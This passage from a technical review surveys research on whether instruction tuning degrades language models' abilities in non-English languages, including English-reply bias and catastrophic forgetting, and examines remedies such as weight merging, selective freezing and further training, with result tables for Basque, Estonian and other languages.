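| Basque text, Basque instructions | 55.2 | 53.7 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Basque text, Basque and English instructions | 63.3 | 61.1 | 74.4 | 62.8 |

After tuning on instructions alone, the Spanish exam score rose slightly, while the English score fell by 4 to 6.5 points. Forgetting should have lowered the Spanish score, since none of these mixtures includes Spanish. The English score fell more when the mixture included English. That loss is uncertain, though. Nearly all the MMLU scores are exact multiples of 1/270, so the test probably had only 270 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 3 points.

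The Spanish score dropped by 3.7 points in the version trained on Basque text and Basque instructions only. Forgetting after longer training could explain the drop. However, the version that also had English instructions scored 61.1% in Spanish, which suggests that the Basque text hadn't erased what the model needed to answer the questions.

Evidence from machine translation is also mixed. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) notes that older translation systems often forgot languages badly after further training, while studies of large language models disagree on whether this happens. A model can also keep the ability to translate from one language into another but lose the reverse direction. This suggests that it hasn't simply lost one of the languages, since that should hurt both directions.

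### Abilities the model stops using

Instruction tuning can lower a model's score on a task without removing its ability to do the task. A base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text should come next. After three solved sums and an unsolved one, for example, it should produce a number, and after a French sentence followed by "English:", it should produce a translation. Instruction tuning teaches the model to treat almost every prompt as a request to an assistant, so when given a pattern to continue, it may respond with an explanation or a question. The model would then seem worse at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, even if it still had everything it needed to do the task.

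Harmon and colleagues credit this idea to 2024 work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, which they summarise as showing that fine-tuning skews how a model infers the task but does not erase its abilities. If that is right, a different prompt should bring back an ability that seems lost.

If a model learns from English requests to treat prompts as requests, the habit should be strongest for prompts that look like the English ones. A prompt in Basque or Yoruba looks less like them, so the model might still read it as it did before tuning, and its scores in those languages might drop less. If the model is simply forgetting, its scores should drop more in languages distant from English.

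Results from matched pairs of base and tuned models don't support the prediction that tuning does less harm in languages more distant from English. Tuning hurt MultiLoKo scores slightly more in the local language than in English, and Llama 3 8B's loss on HellaSwag was no smaller in the Romance and Slavic languages than in the Germanic ones. Habits learned from English data seem to spread easily even to distant languages. A direct test would give a base model and its tuned version several kinds of prompts in each of several languages, and check whether changing the prompt recovers the lost points.

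Better evidence suggests that a model can retain facts despite a low score, though it comes from experiments in one language. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task and then another, and its accuracy on the first task collapsed within about 150 steps of training on the second. When researchers tried to recover the first task at that point, accuracy returned to nearly 100%. At the end of training on the second task, they could still recover 96%.

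Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how training can hide facts in this way. They trained a model on facts about invented people, such as their home towns, with the possible answers split into two lists. They then trained it on facts about new people, using only answers from the second list. Recall of old facts with answers on the first list collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall only declined slowly.

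In their simplified model, the internal key for fact i is

√α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a component that all facts share, eᵢ is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. While the model learns new facts, the internal state of an old fact moves at a rate of about −αδ̄, where δ̄ is the average error gradient for the new facts. This rate is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together towards the new answers. The model then favours answers from the second list, but the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, which is why recall can return.

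Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on real text. When they subtracted the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts. Subtracting a random component of the same size made no difference. When the largest component was left in, recall recovered only if the new facts were arbitrary. If the new facts concerned real products and their makers, the old ones stayed inaccessible, because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company and the common shift remained useful.

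English-only instruction data resembles the case of the products. Because every answer is in English, a general shift towards English words always helps, and nothing in the training reverses it. A fact could therefore remain in the network while the answer becomes harder to produce in Hungarian. This is an extrapolation, since Palit and colleagues didn't compare languages.

The bilingual model supports this explanation somewhat. After English-only training, its predictions of French text soon got worse, but for some time it could still use a French passage to predict English text. A model in that state would read French better than it wrote it. The released models show a similar pattern: their scores change little on most translated exams but clearly fall when they write answers to local questions. Format failures would produce much the same pattern, so it can't confirm the explanation alone.

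### A preference for English answers

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Respond in my Language*, measured a model's shift towards English during instruction tuning. They tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca's 52,000 English instructions and tested it on 70 requests translated into ten languages. The share of replies in the language of the request fell throughout training and ended at 54%. For Llama 2's official chat version, the share was 18%.

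Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X),

where X is an English request and Y is its English answer. Tuning raises P(Y | X), and one way to do this is to raise P(Y), the probability of the English answer whatever the request. That increase would carry over to requests in other languages. The rule doesn't prove that P(Y) rises, because P(X | Y) could rise instead, so the researchers checked. They gave the model requests in French, Swedish and German and computed the probabilities of the English answer and of the same answer in the language of the request. The English answer started out less probable and overtook the other during training.

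Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies that need no instruction data in other languages. The first works during training. It adds a line to each English request asking for a reply in another language, then penalises the model for the English answer by adding

−log(1 − P(Y | X, R))

to the loss, where R is the extra line. The second works while a tuned model is writing. For each token, it adds the log probability from the untuned base model to that of the tuned model, considering only tokens that the base model finds reasonably likely. GPT-3.5 rated the replies, on a scale that runs from 0 to 300 in the table below.

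| Model and method | Right language (%) | Reply quality | Translated MMLU (%) | Translated ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, tuned on English Alpaca | 54.0 | 87 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| The same, with the training penalty | 96.4 | 155 | 37.9 | 39.0 |
| The same amount of data, half of it Chinese | 98.4 | 162 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 18.1 | 52 | – | – |
| The same, with a request for the right language | 55.9 | 65 | – | – |
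| The same, with the base model's probabilities | 72.6 | 147 | – | – |
| The same, with both | 91.9 | 181 | – | – |

The training penalty raised the share of replies in the right language by 42 points but changed exam scores by less than one point. The tendency to reply in English therefore seems to have had almost no effect on multiple-choice accuracy. It should affect scores much more on a written test whose reference answers are in the language of the question. The second remedy's success also shows that the base model still favours the right language when its tuned version doesn't.

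*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its tuned version. A reply passed only if every line was in the language of the request. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, first for the base model and then for the tuned one. Cohere makes the Command R models.

| Model | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Korean | Vietnamese | Chinese |
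|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 99.6 → 0.3 | 100 → 1.0 | 100 → 7.0 | 100 → 0.0 | 98.0 → 17.0 | 93.2 → 10.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.7 → 21.7 | 97.9 → 23.0 | 87.9 → 10.0 | 98.8 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 10.0 | 90.0 → 8.0 |
| Command R | 94.9 → 100 | 81.0 → 100 | 93.9 → 100 | 94.2 → 100 | 83.0 → 99.0 | 68.1 → 98.5 |
| Command R+ | 92.8 → 99.7 | 67.0 → 100 | 90.5 → 99.0 | 93.5 → 100 | 65.7 → 99.0 | 60.9 → 97.5 |

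In some of Llama's worst languages, tuning made the Llama models reply almost entirely in the wrong language, while it largely fixed this problem in the Command R models. In Spanish, 98% of the tuned Llama 3's replies passed the check for replying in the right language. A high pass rate for a base model doesn't mean that its replies were useful, since the base version of Command R often translated a request instead of answering it.

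A controlled experiment by the same team suggests that the language of the tuning data is one cause. The base version of Command R passed 86.2% of the time across all 15 languages tested. Supervised fine-tuning in English lowered the rate to 77.8%, and English preference tuning lowered it to 74.3%. Fine-tuning on a mixture that was still 90% English raised it to 98.3%. English data lowered the rate much less here than the Llama results would suggest, so the amount of tuning or the choice of base model must also matter.

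Solved examples in the prompt can create the same problem. When Marchisio and colleagues gave Command R one example in a different language from the request, its pass rate fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. Five such examples raised the base model's rate from 86.2% to 99.0%. Testing base and tuned models with English examples and questions in another language could therefore show a loss that ordinary users would not encounter.

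The failure that produces an English reply occurs late in the network. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examined which tokens the tuned Llama 3 8B favoured at each layer. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers even when the reply was in the right language. Tokens in the user's language overtook them in the last few layers of successful replies, but never did so in failed ones.

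Nie and colleagues compared this model with a version that had been through multilingual tuning. They identified 100 neurons that contributed to the unwanted switches in the first model but mattered much less in the second. Setting those neurons to zero raised the average share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%, while accuracy on XNLI fell by only 1.5 points. Each layer has 14,336 neurons of this type, so a very small part of the network accounts for much of the problem. Because the study compares two tuned models, it doesn't show that tuning caused the problem. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found the same late change from English to the target language in Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse.

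Like English tuning data, reinforcement learning can pull a model towards English, even when the training problems are in another language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) used reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems translated into Ukrainian, with the reasoning in Ukrainian too. The model drifted back to reasoning in the main language of its pretraining. A reward for correct answers can apparently favour whichever language the model reasons in best.

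Wrong-language answers are unlikely to explain the losses on local facts. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B answered in the right language 99.0% of the time in Marchisio and colleagues' test, yet it lost about a fifth of its base model's correct answers on MultiLoKo. The two tests used different prompts, and replies of a word or two may be in the wrong language more often than long ones, but probably not often enough to explain a loss that large.

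### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Some instruction examples contain facts that the base model never learned, so tuning makes it produce answers that nothing in its weights supports. Training on many such examples might teach the model to give a plausible answer whether or not it has learned the fact.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S and short English questions about people, places and organisations. They first asked the model each question with ten prompts, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

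The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its test accuracy followed a simple formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

Here K is the share of the tuning set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half of the facts in a set are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, once the model has learned the known half. Accuracy drops to 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half.

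The damage can extend to facts that the model knew well. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of a model only on facts it didn't know. At the best stopping point, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had always got right, but after 50 passes through the data, it answered only 55.8%. A version trained for just as long on facts that the base model had known less reliably still answered 97.5%, so long training alone did not cause the drop. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe.

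Applying this to other languages is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one. A model may be able to state a fact in English but not in Chinese, as Gao and colleagues found with their invented places. If developers translate an English instruction set into Swahili, facts that were familiar to the model in English may be unknown to it in Swahili. The harm should then be greatest in the model's weakest languages, and it should grow with each pass through the data. In Chirkova and Nikoulina's small study, translated instructions didn't improve accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

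Ordinary instruction tuning makes only a few passes through its data, which counts against this explanation. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped at the best point, because the model had not yet learned most of them. It is also unclear why English examples would make a model guess more in Hungarian, unless the habit of guessing transfers between languages. Researchers could test the explanation by removing from a translated tuning set every fact that the base model can't produce in that language. If a model tuned on the reduced set did no better than one tuned on the full set, unknown facts would not be the cause.

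### Narrow tuning data

Training improves a model only on what its data contains and does nothing to protect its performance on everything else. A training set dominated by English chat or American topics could therefore weaken performance on Chinese history, whatever language the instructions are in. Palit and colleagues' test with invented people illustrates this mechanism, since recall collapsed only when the new answers all came from one list.

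In models that already followed instructions, Harmon and colleagues found consistently high forgetting after large-scale training on code. Training on a broader mixture caused low to moderate forgetting. However, some of the answers counted as forgotten were only in the wrong format. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, the code models gave the number instead of the letter next to it, and some put their answers inside Python programs. These results are for English, and they may reflect how answers were scored as much as what the models forgot.

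The most direct evidence outside English comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared native and translated instructions. The English topics of the translated data seemed to hurt scores on a Chinese exam more than the translation errors did. *Exploring Continual Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Language Ability in Large Language Model* (2024) reports a related effect on English. Its models were trained on English instructions and then on multilingual ones, and their English got worse when the second set contained different kinds of instructions from the first, which a change of language alone would not explain.

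The Basque study also fits this explanation. Among the model versions trained on Basque text, adding English instructions to the Basque instructions raised MMLU scores by 8 points in English and 7 in Spanish. Neither set included Spanish, so the English instructions probably helped by adding tasks or subjects that the Basque set lacked, though the larger amount of data may also have helped.

Tuning on narrow data can lower or raise scores. Tuning on Alpaca's general instructions halved LLaMAX's arithmetic score in Thai, but Basque instructions raised arithmetic scores in both English and Spanish. The breadth, quality and quantity of tuning data usually vary together, so a fair test would change one at a time.

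### Comparing the networks themselves

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found that instruction tuning had no consistent effect on how similarly models handle verb agreement in different languages. The paper compared five matched pairs of base and tuned models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In each model, it traced the circuits, or groups of network components, that match a verb to its subject, and measured how similar they were across languages. If tuning destroyed much of what a model had learned, it should change how the model works inside. In particular, if English data pulled English away from the other languages, the circuits should become less alike. But verb agreement is a basic skill that a model practises in almost every sentence, so it may survive changes that would damage knowledge of a rare fact.

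Du and colleagues found that base and tuned models handle simple facts in nearly the same places. They also compared how the two versions represent truth. For each model, they averaged the internal states for true statements and for false ones, then took the difference between the averages. That difference is a direction in the model's internal space that separates true statements from false ones. The two models' directions were very similar, and the base model's direction also worked for steering the tuned model.

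Those tests were almost entirely in English, so they don't explain why tuning made Llama 3.1 70B's answers on TruthfulQA far more truthful in English but hardly more so in Basque.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear internal change in the last layer. They plotted the final states that Llama 2 produced for their translated requests. In the base model, the requests formed separate groups by language. After English tuning the groups overlapped, but they stayed apart when tuning included the training penalty. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that the last few layers determine the language of a reply, and it would explain how a tuned model can understand a German request and still answer in English.

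## Can a model gain instruction following without losing ability in a language?

A model can largely gain instruction following without losing ability in a language. The best results come from keeping the existing instruction tuning and adding the language, either by training the tuned model on text in that language or by arithmetic on the weights of released models. But almost every method makes the model worse at something, often English arithmetic or following instructions closely.

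Most of this research aims to add a language that a model handles poorly, not to undo damage from instruction tuning. A model adapted to Basque, for example, may beat the original instruction-tuned model because it was trained on more Basque text. Where results exist, the fairer comparison is with a base model trained on the same Basque text.

### Adding and subtracting weights

The two models in a matched pair have the same weights in the same arrangement, so anyone can subtract one from the other. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the base version of Llama 2 from its tuned version, then added the difference to a base Llama 2 that they had trained further on Chinese text. In symbols,

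N = L + α(T − B),

where B is the base model, T the tuned model, L the base model after further training on the language, and N the new model. The factor α sets how much of the difference to add.

For example, a model with only two weights might have base weights B = (0.50, 0.20) and instruction-tuned weights T = (0.56, 0.18), so the difference, T − B, is (0.06, −0.02). If training on Chinese text moved the base weights to L = (0.49, 0.28), adding the full difference to L would give (0.55, 0.26). Adding the language change, L − B, to T would give the same result.

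The method assumes that each of the two changes keeps its effect when combined with the other. This is not guaranteed, because the effect of changing one weight in a network depends on the other weights.

Adding the difference can also transfer faults from the tuning. When Huang and colleagues added it to a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that others had trained on Chinese, the model answered in Chinese for only 65% of 80 general questions and about 21% of a set of safety questions. Halving α fixed the language but lowered GPT-4's rating of the general answers from 7.07 to 4.61 out of 10. The preference for English answers therefore seems to be part of the weight change that tuning produces. A version already tuned on Chinese instructions avoided the trade-off. With α halved, it scored 7.89 and gave every general answer in Chinese.

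The method protected the model's English. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama 2 7B's English answers at 7.91. A version trained on Chinese text and Chinese instructions scored 1.64, while one trained on Chinese text and given the weight difference scored 7.04. The team also reports that the method preserved knowledge, but the scores on a Chinese exam were between 25.9% and 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

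*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble with language. The team trained two Qwen3 base models on Cantonese and Hong Kong text, then added the difference in weights between Qwen's tuned releases and the original base models. On a set of exams, the merged 8B model scored about 2 points above its tuned release. The merged 30B model scored 1.9 points below its own, mainly because about 4% of its answers to the English MMLU never ended. In a sample problem, the merged 8B model still reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as the tuned release did. The team got the 30B model to reason in Cantonese through further tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded Cantonese. That version scored 1.2 points lower than the merged one, and the reinforcement learning took 1,256 GPU-hours, whereas merging needs no training.

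### Merging in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish

Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, tested merging most systematically. They made four copies of each of three base models and trained each copy on about 3.5 billion tokens of text in a different language. They then merged the copies with the model's instruction-tuned release, first one at a time and then all four together.

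The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, with five solved examples in the prompt. The last column gives three IFEval scores, for the tuned release, the one-language merge and the four-language merge. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys formal requirements such as including a keyword.

| Model and language | Base | Base, after language text | Tuned release | One-language merge | Four-language merge | Instruction following |
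|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 47.4 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 58.4 | 51.7 | 40.2 / 40.0 / 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Galician | 58.9 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 58.7 / 47.9 / 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Catalan | 59.1 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 / 47.0 / 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 66.4 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 63.8 / 50.1 / 51.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Basque | 51.0 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 54.1 / 43.4 / 40.0 |
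| Qwen3 8B, Galician | 61.8 | 62.6 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 56.6 | 76.0 / 63.1 / 62.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, Catalan | 62.8 | 64.6 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 61.3 | 74.6 / 59.5 / 61.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, Spanish | 68.6 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 80.7 / 66.8 / 66.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, Basque | 55.6 | 70.8 | 52.1 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 62.8 / 61.4 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, Galician | 63.4 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 79.0 / 65.8 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, Catalan | 66.6 | 68.1 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 / 66.0 / 67.3 |
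| Qwen3 14B, Spanish | 71.0 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 82.9 / 71.4 / 72.3 |

All twelve one-language merges beat the tuned release on the exams, with the largest gains in Basque. The average English exam score fell in only two of the merges, by less than half a point, but the team did not test instruction following in English.

Qwen3's tuned releases score below their base models in every language, including English, where both lose about 5 points. (These releases usually write out long reasoning before they answer, so a multiple-choice test may understate their ability.) Merging recovers only part of the loss. The merged Qwen3 8B scores 12 points below the Basque-trained base model in Basque and falls slightly short of the original base model in the other three languages. With Llama, whose tuned release lost nothing, the merges beat the original base model in all four languages. The weight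 difference seems to transfer the losses from tuning, just as it transferred the preference for English answers.

Instruction following fell in all twelve one-language merges, by up to 15 points, but the drop depends on the merging method. The main results use a weighted average of whole models. Averaging two models equally adds only half of each model's change to the base, which weakens both changes. Valero and colleagues also tried adding the changes directly, as in the formula above. With this method, Qwen3 8B averaged 72.7 on IFEval, compared with 71.3 for the tuned release and 58.2 for the weighted average. Its exam average was 58.7%, still above the tuned release's 56.0%.

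This merged model follows instructions better than the tuned release, although the team concludes that merged models do not. With Llama, adding the changes raised the Basque score from 40.2 to 50.7 but lowered the Galician score from 58.7 to 35.0. Scaling the language change to about 1.5 times its size or more made the models break down. A developer would have to test each language and model separately.

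### What the added difference improves

Other projects found larger gains in instruction following. In *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) took the difference in weights between the tuned and base releases of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to a version of the base model trained on Basque text. Native speakers judged 69% of the resulting model's answers to 100 Basque instructions correct, compared with 15% for the tuned release. The English score, marked by GPT-4o, fell from 81% to 76%. Tuning the same Basque-trained model on 261,000 translated instructions, with some English ones mixed in, reached only 42% in Basque and 63% in English. IFEval would not measure much of this improvement, since an answer can obey a rule about keywords and still be wrong or written in poor Basque.

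*EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly which abilities the weight difference brings. The team trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture that included 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, then tuned it mostly on English data. They compared the resulting model with and without half of Llama's own weight difference added. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned release | Estonian model | Estonian model plus difference |
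|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian instruction following | 38.0 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Estonian national exams | 50.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Estonian trivia | 28.9 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| Estonian TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 35.3 | 37.9 |
| English instruction following | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| English GSM8K | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| English exams (MMLU-Redux) | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| English TruthfulQA | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

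The difference raised the Estonian exam score by 12 points, even though it comes from a model that is poor at Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that it contains ways of following instructions and reasoning that don't depend on the language, though they say the mechanism is unclear. The trivia score barely moved, which supports their suggestion. The difference seems to have helped the model use what it had learned from Estonian text without adding facts. That would also be consistent with a loss in which a model keeps its knowledge but uses it badly.

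Merging restored the model's English arithmetic and instruction following, but its truthfulness score stayed 16 points below the tuned release's. In direct comparisons over 80 short conversations, Estonian speakers significantly preferred the merged model on every measure. On a public site where people voted on answers to their own questions, the two versions scored almost the same, 1,384 and 1,376.

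Results for reasoning are less consistent in other work. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) propose LAYRA, which trains small add-on matrices in the first ten and last two layers, along with the embedding and output layers. It freezes the middle layers, where earlier work suggests that models reason in English. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Swahili, Urdu or Galician text, then added 70% of the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned release.

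XNLI scores rose in all three languages compared with the tuned releases. MGSM scores rose in Swahili and Urdu but fell in Galician, and MMLU scores fell in Urdu and Galician. English scores stayed high.

Owodunni and Kumar found no clear reason for the losses. They suspect known weaknesses of simple weight arithmetic and, for Urdu, the way the models split its script into tokens. Tokenization can't explain the loss in Galician, which uses the Latin alphabet and is close to Spanish and Portuguese. A model that already reads Galician fairly well may have little to gain from more text, so any interference between the two changes would show up as a loss. The Iberian results fit this explanation, since merging added 9 to 12 points in Basque but only 2 to 4 in Galician.

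### Teaching Basque to a tuned model

The Basque study discussed earlier, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, also covers alternatives to merging. The researchers trained both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on combinations of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. The tuned model wrote the English instructions, including both requests and answers, and a Basque-trained base model translated them into Basque.

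About 1,680 Basque speakers then compared pairs of answers to their own questions, 12,890 times in all. The team turned these votes into a strength θ for each model, so that model i should beat model j with probability

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ),

and reported 400θ + 1,000 as the preference score. A lead of 100 points means winning about 56% of the time. The other columns of the table are percentages.

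| Starting model | Added training data | Average of 14 Basque tests | Basque MGSM | English MGSM | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 48.4 | 26.4 | 55.2 | – |
| Base | Basque text, English instructions | 60.9 | 47.2 | 79.2 | 1,017 |
| Base | Basque text, Basque instructions | 59.0 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 985 |
| Base | Basque text, both instructions | 61.2 | 48.4 | 74.4 | 1,025 |
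| Tuned | None | 51.8 | 45.6 | 87.2 | 722 |
| Tuned | Basque instructions | 56.8 | 27.2 | 80.0 | 918 |
| Tuned | Basque text | 62.7 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 942 |
| Tuned | Basque text, English instructions | 64.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 | 1,038 |
| Tuned | Basque text, Basque instructions | 63.7 | 46.4 | 72.0 | 1,050 |
| Tuned | Basque text, both instructions | 64.2 | 50.8 | 84.8 | 1,050 |

Starting from the tuned model worked better than starting from the base model with every combination of text and instructions. English instructions gave the best score on MGSM, the Basque arithmetic test, at 54.0%, compared with 46.4% for Basque instructions. The test is small, so this gap could be partly chance. People preferred the model trained on Basque instructions, but the margin was too small to be meaningful.

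The two measures diverge much more for the tuned model that was trained on Basque instructions but no Basque text. Its arithmetic score fell from 45.6% to 27.2%, while its preference score rose by almost 200 points. The original tuned release had written such poor Basque that people preferred almost any improvement in the language, and they may have asked few arithmetic questions. Across all the models, average scores on the Basque tests agreed well with people's votes (rank correlation above 0.80).

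Training the tuned model on Basque text alone lowered its English arithmetic score from 87.2% to 68.4%. Adding English instructions limited the drop to 6 points, and adding both English and Basque instructions limited it to 2.4 points. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on Basque text and English instructions kept its English arithmetic score of 94.8%, but its English score for choosing the right ending to a story fell from 85.4% to 79.0%.

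The same study directly tests whether instruction tuning harms ability in a language. After training on only Basque text, the base model scored 53.6% on more than 5,000 questions from official Basque language exams. Tuning it on English, Basque or mixed instructions lowered the score to 48.3%, 47.8% or 49.0%, respectively. With so many questions, the standard error is below one point, so chance can't explain the drop. Scores on Basque trivia and public-service exams also fell, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 36.0% to 45.6% with the English instructions.

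A shortage of Basque in the tuning data can't be the whole cause, because Basque instructions did as much damage as English ones. Including the Basque text again during tuning didn't prevent the loss either. But when the already tuned model was trained on the same text and instructions, it scored between 52.1% and 52.8% on the language exams, close to the Basque-trained base model. This is likely in part because the tuned model had written the original instructions and answers itself, so imitating them required much less change from it than from the base model. The damage may therefore depend on how far tuning moves the weights.

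Merging can match this kind of training. Valero and colleagues made one of their Basque merges by adding the weight changes directly, without further training of the tuned model. It scored 61.5% on their exams and 50.7 on IFEval, compared with 61.8% and 46.8 for the Basque study's best 8B release.

### Freezing the weights that matter most

Training an instruction-tuned model on raw text in a new language can damage it, because the text lacks the chat format that the model learned to respond to. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) trained instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models on 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. The models' scores on English chat, instruction following and arithmetic fell by about a third.

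To prevent this, the team first ran 500 English instruction examples through the model and gave each weight an importance score,

s = |w| × ‖x‖,

where w is the weight and ‖x‖ measures how strongly its input was active over those examples. They added up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, froze the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trained the rest. The average loss in English shrank to 5.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.7% for the 13-billion one. The 7B model also did better in the new languages than one with all its weights free to change.

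An earlier method that freezes about half the weights at random lost 18.0% and 15.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because that method freezes whole matrices instead of columns, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from overwriting particular weights. This is good evidence that language training can cause a model to forget English skills, which is the reverse of losing a language during instruction tuning.

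Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that merging after training largely fails to prevent such losses, but this is too strong given the Estonian results. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) also favours training the tuned model directly, then restoring some of the original model's information without further training. It reports that this method scores better on chat and English tasks than adding the weight difference to a base model does, and that its scores in the new languages are competitive. However, apart from MGSM, the paper tested chat and instruction following mainly in English.
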